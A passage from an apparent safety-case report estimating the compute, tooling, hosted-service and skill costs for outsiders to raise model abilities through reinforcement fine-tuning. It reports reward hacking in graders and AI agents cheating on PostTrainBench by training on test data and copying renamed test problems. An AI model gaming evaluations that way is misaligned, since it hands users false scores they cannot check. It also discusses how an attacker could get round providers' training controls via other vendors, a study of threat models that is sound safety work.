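| Twice C_mid | 80% |
| Four times C_mid | 94% |
| Ten times C_mid | 99% |

Doubling the budget adds 30 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 14 when it goes from two to four times C_mid. A developer can therefore get nearly all the gain with much less than the largest budget. The flat start of the curve is a bigger problem for evaluators, because a developer who tries a short run and sees almost no improvement may be at one-tenth of C_mid, where even a run that will eventually succeed has improved little.

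The curve could also help evaluators. A developer could in principle run part of an attacker's training and use the curve to estimate the result of the rest. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and predicted the next 8,000 well. They did the same for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, using the first 50,000. However, these forecasts are for problems like those in the training set and assume that the recipe stays the same. They also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve fits badly. Khatri and colleagues used GB200 processors, which are several times faster than A100s, so the entire sail run would fall well within the period they left out. The curve is therefore better evidence about companies with large budgets than about someone with a few hundred dollars.

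More computing cannot raise the ceiling A, but other choices can. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the model's final calculation in a more precise number format raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% for one common recipe. A user who didn't know about this could spend any amount on that recipe and still fall short of someone who did. (The change made little difference when they removed it from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, which had other safeguards against numerical errors.)

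Small batches improved the model faster at first, but larger batches overtook them. Similarly, limiting answers to about 14,000 tokens gave faster early progress than allowing 32,000, but a lower final score. These settings suit an attacker with little money, whose run will end long before these settings limit its performance. Developers who test only with a recipe designed for large runs might therefore underestimate what an attacker can achieve on a small budget.

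Starting from a better model was the most effective way to save compute. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Anyone who downloads a stronger open-weight model gets this advantage without paying for the pretraining. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability by fine-tuning therefore falls each time someone releases a stronger model.

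### Reported runs and what their hours include

Published runs range from about a hundred GPU-hours to hundreds of thousands. The dollar figures below assume $2 per GPU-hour for every type of processor. GB200s and H800s are newer and usually more expensive than A100s, so the larger estimates are probably too low.

| Run | Model | Processors | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Result | Hours cover |
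|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail problem | 1.5B | 8 A100s | About 110 (estimate) | $220 | Six-benchmark average from 17.6% to 35.0% | One run |
| ProRL | 1.5B | Not stated | 16,000 | $32,000 | Rivals larger models on some benchmarks | One run |
| ScaleRL, Scout | 17B active | GB200s | 50,000 | $100,000 | Beat the 8B model | One run |
| ScaleRL, 8B | 8B | GB200s | 100,000 | $200,000 | Matched the forecast made at 50,000 hours | One run |
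| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | H800s | 100,000 | $200,000 | AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% | One run |
| All ScaleRL experiments | Mostly 8B | GB200s | Over 400,000 | Over $800,000 | A tested recipe | All runs |

Khatri and colleagues give the figures for ProRL and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and add that DeepSeek's run used only 3.75% as much computing as the model's pretraining. DeepSeek's run took about 68 seconds of processor time per answer, compared with an estimated 0.2 seconds for the sail problem, because its model was far larger and wrote much longer solutions.

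ProRL is the most relevant comparison for an inability argument because it claims that long training let the model solve problems it could not solve before. It used a model the same size as the sail run's and about 145 times as many GPU-hours. If the claim is right, training that adds an ability, rather than drawing out one the model already has, can raise the cost from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands. One comparison cannot establish a general price, and the two runs used different processors, tasks and answer lengths. But the difference is large enough that a claim of inability should state which kind of training its budget limit is meant to cover.

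The last row shows that a successful run can cost much less than the research behind it. The largest ScaleRL run used at most a quarter of the hours in the whole study. Khatri and colleagues spent much of the rest comparing algorithms in runs of 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours, some of which became unstable. Wang and colleagues' figure of $220 also excludes the ranking run, the other problems they tried and the variations on the training objective. An attacker who starts from nothing must pay for experiments like these, while one who copies a published recipe pays mainly for the final run, plus any work needed to adapt the recipe to a new kind of task.

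### Long agent tasks

Answering a mathematics problem requires only running the model, but a model that acts as an agent also has to wait for commands to run, programs to compile or web pages to load. This waiting adds to the bill because a rented processor costs the same whether it is working or idle.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model is being trained to configure servers. In each attempt it writes 10,000 tokens, reads 20,000 tokens of command output and issues 50 commands that take ten seconds each. The run uses eight A100s and lasts for 100 steps, with 64 parallel attempts per step. In each attempt, the commands take 500 seconds, and writing takes another 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The reference pass and the update then take about 170 seconds per step.

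| | Commands take 10 seconds | Commands finish instantly |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 870 seconds | 370 seconds |
| GPU-hours for the run | 194 | 83 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $390 | $165 |
| Attempts per GPU-hour | 33 | 77 |

The slow commands more than double the cost, although the model does the same amount of work. In the first case, the processors have only about 215 seconds of work in each step and are idle for three-quarters of the time. The run also needs 64 separate machines to carry out the commands, for a total of about 1,200 machine-hours. Renting more processors would not help much, because each step must wait for its slowest attempt to finish.

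Processors sit idle even when training on mathematics, because short answers finish before long ones. Khatri and colleagues reduce this idle time by having some processors generate answers continuously while others update the model. Whenever an update finishes, the generating processors switch to the new weights, even halfway through an answer. This reached about the same performance ceiling as the usual method with less computing. Agent training could benefit more because its waits are longer. However, the method complicates the software, and the researchers tested it only on problems without an environment.

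The agent's low number of attempts per hour matters most when the model seldom succeeds. The sail run produced about 19,000 answers per GPU-hour, compared with 33 for the imagined agent. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it needs about 104 attempts to produce one group of eight that contains both successes and failures. This takes about 20 seconds of GPU time at the sail run's rate and about three GPU-hours, or $6, at the agent's. With a success rate of 0.1%, the times rise to about three minutes and 30 GPU-hours, or $60, so one useful group in the agent task costs more than hundreds in mathematics.

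Grading each command separately, as Jesson's command-line run apparently did, can avoid much of this expense. The environment then needs to run only far enough to judge one step, or not at all if the grader can compare the command with a known good one. However, the user needs better data and a better grader, because this method requires recordings of successful work and some way to tell a good step from a bad one.

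## Open-source tools and hosted services

The estimates above are based on a training system that already works. Such a system needs a generator to write the answers, a grader to score them, a trainer to update the model, and a way to copy the updated weights back to the generator. Free software now handles most of the work of connecting these parts, and hosted services handle nearly all of it.

### How the parts fit together

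The generator and the trainer run the same model, usually in different programs. According to *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's training library, generation programs are designed to produce as many tokens per second as possible, while training programs are designed mainly for numerical stability and often use a more precise number format.

Generation takes most of the training time, 80% according to OpenRLHF, a rival library. That share is surprisingly large, because generating a token takes only 2N of the 10N operations counted in the previous section. If both figures held for the same run, the processors would perform operations 16 times faster while updating the model than while generating. Generation is slower because the generator has to fetch the weights again for each new token, whereas the trainer can process a whole answer at once. If generation takes 80%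 of the time, doubling its speed would shorten the run by 40%, while doubling the trainer's speed would shorten it by at most 10%.

The generator and the program that updates the model can share processors or use separate ones. Hugging Face's library makes them share by default. No processors then sit idle while one program waits for the other, but both programs have to fit in the processors' memory. If they don't fit, the generator can move its weights to ordinary computer memory during each update. Separate processors remove the need to fit both programs in the same memory, but one set waits for the other unless generation and updating overlap.

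After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the generator because its copy of the model is out of date. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 14 GB at every step, which would take nearly two minutes over a one-gigabit network connection. The processors therefore need to be in the same machine or on a fast network. LoRA can make the transfer much smaller, since the smallest adapter that Thinking Machines Lab tested would take up about 6 MB.

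Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently. The trainer then learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote, which Hugging Face notes can make training unstable. The usual remedy is to weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.45, the token gets a weight of 0.9. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small errors build up. A ratio of 0.999 for each of 1,000 tokens gives 0.37 for the answer. Hugging Face's library therefore limits how large the ratios can get, or discards the extreme ones. More precise arithmetic also reduces the mismatch, which may be why it raised the performance ceiling so much for one of Khatri and colleagues' recipes.

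The grader is often the simplest part to connect. In OpenRLHF, it can be a single Python function that takes prompts, answers and reference answers and returns scores. The sample function in the project's README assigns scores of 0 or 1 at random and has a comment with an instruction to replace it. Because some models improve even with random grades, a user who forgets to do so might not notice the mistake for a while.

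### TRL

Hugging Face maintains TRL, which is probably the easiest of the three main libraries to start with. Its introductory GRPO example is a script of about ten lines that trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems. Training takes about a day on eight GPUs, which comes to 192 GPU-hours, or about $380 at the $2 rate used above. The estimate for the sail run was only 110 GPU-hours, although its model was three times as large. A beginner who wants a quick trial therefore needs a short run as well as a small model.

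TRL's largest example, for models with 70 billion parameters or more, uses five machines with eight processors each, four for training and one for generation. These 40 processors are about twice the minimum number of A100s estimated in the previous section, and would cost $80 an hour at the same rate. By default, TRL leaves out the reference copy of the model, which saves memory and computation.

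For tasks with many turns, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* distinguishes tools from environments. A tool such as a calculator handles each call independently, while in an environment such as a web browser, what the model sees next depends on its earlier actions. In each turn, the trainer has the model generate text, runs any tool call in it, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue.

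Reinforcement learning requires the exact tokens the model wrote and their probabilities, so it is hard to train a finished agent that runs with its own model inside a container and returns only a log of its actions. TRL's integration with Harbor, a system of isolated containers, does not support such agents. However, Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* describes an experimental method that trains a complete coding agent, with its own planner, tools and stopping rule, while separate software records what the agent does. Users of this method do not have to rebuild the agent inside the training program.

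### verl

The verl library is designed for larger systems. Its README lists support for models of up to 671 billion parameters, hundreds of processors, and LoRA training spread over several processors. It runs on AMD and Ascend processors as well as Nvidia's.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. *Training DeepSeek 671b*, a page from the verl-derived project nano-verl, gives settings for training a model of this size on 32, 64, 128 or 256 processors. At 20 bytes per parameter, full training would need about 13,400 GB of memory, but 32 processors with 80 GB each have only 2,560 GB. The smaller set-ups therefore keep some of the optimizer's data in ordinary computer memory, which is slower.

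The same page includes a benchmark on 96 GPUs. Each step took 1,700 seconds, including 1,050 seconds (62%) to generate answers averaging 1,960 tokens. Each step used about 45 GPU-hours, so 100 steps would take two days and cost roughly $9,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs reached 19% of their maximum speed, which suggests that the 25% assumed in the previous section was slightly optimistic for a model this large.

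In a talk on the *verl* library, Guo (2025) describes two features for long agent tasks. One is a generator that returns each answer as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the rest of the batch. This helps when one attempt needs three commands and another needs fifty. The other passes tokens instead of text between parts of the system. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so a system that converts tokens to text and back may train the model on tokens it never produced.

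### OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF uses Ray to assign work to processors, vLLM to generate answers and DeepSpeed to do the training. Enterprise DNA, a software directory, lists OpenRLHF's licence as Apache-2.0, which allows anyone to use and modify the code, including commercially. The main example in the README trains a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on a single machine with eight processors. The project claims to support models with 70 billion parameters or more, and hundreds of billions with Molt, a newer training component.

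*OpenRLHF* argues that other libraries are too complicated for newcomers, and that the OpenRLHF library needs much less code and runs 1.22 to 1.68 times as fast. The library's developers made these measurements themselves, and competing libraries change quickly.

OpenRLHF's README lists LoRA as a feature, but its agent-training documentation warns that the combination of Ray and vLLM does not currently support it. OpenRLHF uses this combination for all its reinforcement learning, so the LoRA option presumably works only for other kinds of training, such as supervised fine-tuning. Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model does not fit on one A100, so TRL or verl is a better choice for someone with a single GPU.

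OpenRLHF includes a training script for ProRL V2, a successor to the 16,000-GPU-hour ProRL run. Users who want to repeat this research still have to pay for the GPUs, but they do not have to work out the training method themselves.

In September 2026, the project added FlashREINFORCE, an algorithm for agent tasks that needs only one attempt per prompt. It compares each attempt with the average of the whole batch, so it doesn't need eight clean copies of the same environment, but the comparison is noisier. If a batch averages 50%, a success on a task the model nearly always solves earns the same credit as a success on one it nearly always fails, whereas GRPO would give the rare success far more credit.

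| | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Hugging Face | verl project | OpenRLHF project |
| Example on few processors | 0.5B model on 8 processors | 671B model on 32 processors | 8B model on 8 processors |
| Largest models covered | 70B and above | 671B | 70B and above (hundreds of billions with Molt) |
| LoRA for reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, including across several processors | Apparently not |
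| Tool use over many turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The processor numbers come from worked examples and are not minimum requirements.

### What free software leaves to pay for

Storage is usually a minor expense compared with processors, whose cost the previous section estimated. Saving 100 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 TB, which costs $70 a month at an assumed $0.05 per gigabyte per month. A hundred of the smallest LoRA adapters would fit on a cheap memory stick. One copy of a 671-billion-parameter model, however, takes 1.3 TB, and the benchmark above also used 1,500 GB of ordinary memory.

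The work of running isolated environments is a bigger burden than the rent. The server-configuration example in the previous section needed about 1,200 machine-hours, which would cost $60 if a small virtual machine rents for $0.05 an hour, compared with $390 for the processors. But the machines have to handle 3,200 commands at every step from the 64 parallel attempts. Microsoft (2026), in *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning*, advises customers to set time limits and rate limits on their tools, record errors, and plan how to retry failed calls, so that a few slow responses do not cause a surge of repeated requests. This advice is for customers of a hosted service, who still have to do this work even though they pay someone else to run the training.

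Engineering time can cost more than everything else on a small run. An engineer who charges $100 an hour and spends three days getting the software to work costs $2,400, about eleven times the estimated rent for the sail run. OpenRLHF's developers recommend using a prepared container and removing several conflicting packages before installing the software. They have also renamed many of its options, so commands copied from an older tutorial no longer work, and keeping up with such changes takes some of the engineer's time. Attackers who do this work themselves save the $2,400 but still need the skill.

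### OpenAI's prices and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices o4-mini training at $100 per hour. OpenAI charges for time spent generating answers, grading them, updating the model and running validation tests. It does not charge for queueing, checking the data or testing the finished model for safety. In the guide's example, a six-hour job includes four billable hours and costs $400. If the grader is an OpenAI model, the customer also pays the usual rate for the tokens it uses.

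The log in OpenAI's RFT guide includes a step that took 12 minutes. At this price, that step would cost $20, or about four cents for each of the 500 or so answers, and twenty such steps would cost $400. The sail run's estimated cost was about a hundredth of a cent per answer, but o4-mini is a much more capable model and its answers were longer. An hour of OpenAI's service costs as much as renting 50 A100s for an hour at the rate assumed here, and OpenAI does not tell customers how many processors they are getting.

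Because OpenAI bills by time, a slow grader makes a run more expensive. OpenAI warns that grading with a reasoning model can take ten times as long as grading with an ordinary one. Frequent testing also adds to the bill, and customers can easily overlook it. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, which covered the same model in 2025, gave the defaults as testing after every step and sampling five answers to each test item. With 100 test items, each test would require 500 answers, as many as the model wrote for training in the step from OpenAI's log.

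OpenAI began withdrawing its fine-tuning service in May 2026, starting with new customers. From 2 July, it also stopped accepting jobs from existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers keep access until January 2027, but they will lose reinforcement fine-tuning more than two months earlier, when OpenAI shuts down o4-mini.

On 22 April, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down o4-mini, in line with its minimum for generally available models. A company that finished fine-tuning o4-mini that week could therefore use the resulting model for only six months before having to train or choose another. The company can keep its tasks and possibly its grader, but not the trained weights.

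### Microsoft and services for open-weight models

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, and it has expanded RFT there while OpenAI has been closing its own RFT service. Microsoft made o4-mini training generally available in October 2025 and offered it from 13 regions by April 2026. Its documentation still listed GPT-5 training as a private preview in late May, but on 30 May Microsoft (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that it had moved GPT-5 training to "gated GA", meaning that it is ready for production use but customers need approval.

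Three weeks after OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers, Microsoft was offering approved customers RFT on GPT-5, a stronger model than the one in OpenAI's guide. This option may not last either, because OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its service on 11 December 2026, although Microsoft has a separate retirement schedule.

Microsoft pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest saved model or continue with no further limit, so the pause protects against unexpected bills but would not stop someone willing to spend more. Microsoft's 2025 preview documentation also describes automatic screening of training and test data, much like OpenAI's screening.

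The service restricts the grader too. A customer can supply Python code, but it runs on one processor core with 2 GB of memory, has no network access and must finish within two minutes. This is enough to check a number or a short program, but it rules out grading that needs a long simulation, large software or a call to another machine. Microsoft is previewing graders that run on the customer's own server, which would remove these limits. In late 2025 it also began a private preview of training for models that use a customer's tools.

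Microsoft has also offered a fine-tuning tier at half the usual training cost for customers who can tolerate interruptions. It allows up to ten jobs at once, which could matter more than the discount because a customer can try ten graders or settings in parallel.

Other services, such as Tinker from Thinking Machines Lab and Fireworks' training platform, let users train on rented processors without setting up a cluster. The open-source program rLLM can send the same kind of training job to either of them or to verl on the user's own hardware, so someone who has prepared a task in rLLM can change provider, or move to their own processors, with much less work than starting again. Its basic installation needs only one machine, which directs the training through Tinker. Choosing a provider, testing the model and starting training take one command each, but a new task still needs its own agent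 and grader.

### Convenience and control

A customer using a hosted service for a closed model only has to supply good tasks, a reliable grader and, for agents, a working environment. For a company with a few hundred contracts and no machine learning staff, this could easily be worth $400.

In exchange, the customer gives up control over the training. Microsoft lets customers set the number of passes through the data, the amount of reasoning and the amount of computing used to explore answers. In the 2025 preview, customers could set exploration to between half and three times its normal level. Someone whose model succeeds once in a thousand attempts might want far more answers per task than that range allows. With TRL, verl or OpenRLHF, they can sample as many as their computing budget allows and change the algorithm.

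The open-source tools need access to a model's weights, so they cannot train a closed model such as GPT-5. An attacker who needs an ability that only closed models come close to having must either persuade a provider to train one or spend more on training an open-weight model that starts further from that ability.

In a safety case, data screening, customer approval and withdrawal of the service are all forms of control. They make a closed model harder to train but don't reduce its ability to learn. A developer that relies on them has to account for every company allowed to offer training. For example, if OpenAI argued that outsiders could not improve GPT-5 because it had closed its own fine-tuning platform, it would be overlooking customers who can train the model through Microsoft.

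Open-source training software is as hard to withdraw as the weights of an open model. If Hugging Face stopped maintaining TRL, existing copies would keep working, and so would the models people had trained with them.

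## Skill needed to make a run succeed

Training software can run without errors and still produce a model that is no better than before, or worse. To prevent this, or at least notice it, users need to know how to run the software, which includes choosing settings such as the learning rate. They also need to know how to design the tasks and the grader, which requires knowledge of the subject, and how to judge whether a higher score reflects a real gain. Preventing or noticing each of the four failures below takes at least one of these three skills.

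### Graders that reward the wrong answer

Reward hacking starts when a grader gives points for something other than the intended task. Wang and colleagues produced a simple case by changing the answer key of the sail problem, whose correct answer is about 12.7.

| Answer key | Did the model learn to match it? | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 12.8 (original) | Yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
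| 4 (wrong, but an answer the model sometimes gave) | Yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| An arbitrary large number | No | 64.4% | 9.6% |

With a key of 4, the training score rose as it should in a good run, but the model ended up 18 points lower on MATH500 than with the original key, and lower even than the model whose key was impossible to guess. The warning sign is a training score that rises while the score on a separate test lags behind. Someone who watches only the training score will miss this failure, as they would have missed the one in Alam and Rastogi's scheduling experiment, where the model learned to submit a sorted list instead of a schedule.

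Weak graders do not always lead to reward hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how models learn to cheat. The research group found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit over from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in supervised fine-tuning, so a grader that works with one model may fail with another.

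Simple precautions can also help. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests AI agents that use tools, closing off easy exploits lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, implying a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents did no worse at their tasks. In 72% of cheating cases, the agent's written reasoning included a rationale for the exploit, so a user can catch many of them by reading transcripts. But some models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so graders are most likely to be exploited on tasks that the model can seldom do honestly.

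### Loss of variety and early decline

As training makes the model's most common approach more likely, its answers become more alike, and GRPO has fewer score differences to learn from. The training log then shows a rising share of groups with identical scores and falling entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

On the sail problem, Wang and colleagues' entropy bonus added 2.3 points to the average score. They gained another 0.8 points by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. A bonus three times as large did slightly worse, and they warn that too large a bonus can make training unstable.

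Too much variety in a model's answers is also a warning sign. After about 1,300 steps, the model's answers to the sail problem became much longer and their entropy rose, shortly before they became unreadable.

Settings that work for one model can make another worse. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 2,000 steps, but nearly all their runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to lose accuracy before step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen. They suggest that a distilled model may need more examples to keep training stable, but they did not test this. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, however, trained more stably on one problem than on 1,209.

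Because Wang and colleagues saved copies of each model regularly, they could return to one from before the decline. Someone who followed their recipe with Llama and kept only the final copy might have concluded that reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't work on that model. A developer testing whether outsiders could improve its model could make the same mistake.

### Rounding errors

The small mismatch between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities can grow until the model's performance collapses. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the mismatch to differences in number formats, in where the two programs round, and in the order in which they add numbers. The order matters because of rounding. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, keeps only eight binary digits of precision. If a program rounds to BF16 after every addition, 256 + 1 gives 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice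 still gives 256, while adding the two ones together first gives 258.

FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps eleven binary digits, so its rounding errors are about one-eighth as large as BF16's. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) identifies BF16 as the main cause of the mismatch and reports that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates it. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of sizes, and BF16's wide range helps keep pretraining stable.

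The mismatch between the generator and the trainer is worse in mixture-of-experts models because, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects for a token. *FP8-RL* (2026) surveys remedies, including recording the generator's selections and making the trainer repeat them.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that better arithmetic is not the whole answer because the mismatch changes as training goes on, and reports that halving the learning rate at intervals kept it at a safe level. Both explanations could be right, since rounding could cause a mismatch that large updates then increase. Either way, a user can monitor the mismatch by logging the difference between the two programs' probabilities, but a beginner is unlikely to know that this number matters.

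A change in number format can also distort the measured gain from training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the training program that Wang and colleagues used saves models in a 32-bit format. Saving the untrained model this way raised its score from 36.0% to 39.6% on MATH500 and from 28.1% to 34.7% on AMC 2023. The effect on MATH500 was only 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.2 points for the Llama model.

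Wang and colleagues measured their starting scores on the downloaded model and their final scores on saved copies, which used a different number format. That difference, rather than training, may account for about two points of the 17.4-point average gain attributed to the sail problem. Changing one entry in a saved configuration file removes the discrepancy, but most users would have no reason to suspect it.

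### Choosing the best copy on the test set

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the reported gain. The training log doesn't show this mistake, so users can detect it only by evaluating the chosen checkpoint on a new test set.

The size of the effect depends on the rule for choosing a copy. Wang and colleagues published results for the copy with the best average, and also the best score that any copy achieved on each benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 1,209 problems, AIME 2024 accuracy was 25.8% by the first rule and 34.6% by the second. Both scores come from the same training run, so the 8.8-point difference is entirely due to how they chose the copy.

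Repeating a run also makes it tempting to report only the best result. Two runs with identical settings differ if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the sampling and the order of the tasks. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of two points, someone who tries five seeds and reports the best one can expect a score about 2.3 points above the average run. The remedy is to choose the copy of the model and the seed on one set of tasks, then report the score on another.

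### What recipes and hosted services replace

Published recipes and hosted services mostly replace skill in running the software.

| Skill | Published recipe | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software | Most of it, for the model the recipe was tested on | Nearly all of it |
| Designing tasks and graders | Only if the user wants to train on the same kind of task | Grader templates, but no knowledge of the customer's subject |
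| Judging the gain | A starting score to compare with | Scores on test items that the customer supplies |

A recipe saves a user from finding the right learning rate, but nobody can test it on every model. Its defaults can also introduce mistakes, such as the change of number format. A hosted provider can test its settings on the few models it offers. It also controls both the generator and the trainer, so customers don't have to deal with rounding errors themselves.

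Neither of them can determine whether a tax firm's grader rewards sound reasoning about tax. A provider also cannot know whether a customer's test items are nearly the same as the training items, or whether the customer tried twenty graders and reported only the best. For common tasks such as school mathematics, public datasets and answer-checking programs also supply much of the design work, but users with unusual tasks get the least help.

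### AI agents that train other models

AI coding agents might supply the missing skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave each agent one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven benchmarks to improve it on. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor. It received no training data or starter code and had to do all the work itself.

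The benchmark's overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the official instruction-tuned models − score of the base models)

so one point on AIME 2025, where official training had added 27.5 points, counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where it had added 83.5.

The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions. Putting a few examples in the prompt was enough to raise the untrained models to 18.1%, which makes the agent's score less impressive. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% relatively easily, mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers correctly, but to find it much harder to approach 50%.

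By November 2026, agents had passed 30%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, in which several agents based on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 divide the work. The benchmark's maintainers tightened its rules against cheating in July, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those from March.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol (November) | TrainExplorer (November) | Official versions |
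|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
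| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Agents do best at training models to make function calls, where the model mostly has to learn an exact format. Their models now beat the developers' own versions on this task, although the developers were training general-purpose models and the agents could concentrate on one test. Agents do much worse on competition mathematics, which depends more on reasoning than on format. On GPQA, even the best systems score only a few points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

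One of the runs shows how much routine engineering an agent can do. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of Google's base model Gemma-3-4B. It found a dataset and wrote a filter to remove test problems from it, but its first training run timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to a tenth, trained again and fixed a missing configuration file that had stopped the model from loading. The model had solved none of 20 problems before training, and it scored 37.3% on HumanEval afterward. The processor cost at most about $30. The agent's fees were $4.62, compared with $2,400 for the three days of an engineer's time in the earlier estimate.

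However, PostTrainBench is only indirect evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning, because the agents in the March study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning and with simple graders that checked for an exact answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Ten hours on an H100 would have been enough for a short run, since the first 60 steps on the sail problem took an estimated three hours on a slower processor. Limited compute therefore doesn't fully explain why the agents didn't use GRPO more.

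The agents' results also varied widely. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 averaged 41.0% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Both the agent's new approach each time and random seeds contributed to this variation, so the result of one attempt is a poor guide to the next.

### Mistakes that agents still make

The engineering errors are becoming less common. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 attempts by frontier models to train smaller ones, and another 100 made with written advice about common mistakes. Attempts with too little training data fell from 22 to 3. Attempts in which the trained model didn't stop writing at the end of its answer, because the frontier model had mishandled the marker that ends an answer, fell from 23 to 14. Failures to submit a final model fell from 4 to none.

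This kind of skill can also go into a model's weights. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 324 sessions in which stronger agents had trained other models successfully. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% under the same conditions. Before this training, it had managed to complete a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and afterwards it did so in all 28. (All the agents in this comparison had the help of prepared instructions and downloaded datasets, but a less powerful processor than the official one.)

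The fine-tuned agent remained weak at improving models' performance in competition mathematics. On a shorter version of the benchmark, it scored zero for AIME 2025, meaning no improvement over the untrained models. According to Gao and colleagues, the stronger agents had seldom succeeded on hard mathematics, so there were few successful sessions to learn from.

Agents are worse at deciding what to try next. *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to a different training strategy only 9.5% of the time, and that agents often change the data and the training settings at once, so they cannot tell which change helped. The TrainExplorer system first lists strategies from more than 300 research papers, then changes one component at a time. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model in both, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code 31.7%. An experienced researcher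 would take both of these steps by habit, and software seems able to supply part of that skill.

Agents also cheat, which is a problem for users who cannot judge the results themselves. Rank and colleagues used another language model to check for test data in the training sets and other rule violations. It flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, including one in which the agent had copied test problems and renamed the functions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the BFCL test questions, which are in a file labelled "train". An agent working for a private user could do the same, and the user would see only an excellent score. Separate test items that the agent cannot see are therefore more important when an agent does the training.

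### Agents and open-ended research

PostTrainBench gives agents a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents manage without one. In the summer of 2026, the team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for model use and additional credit for processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

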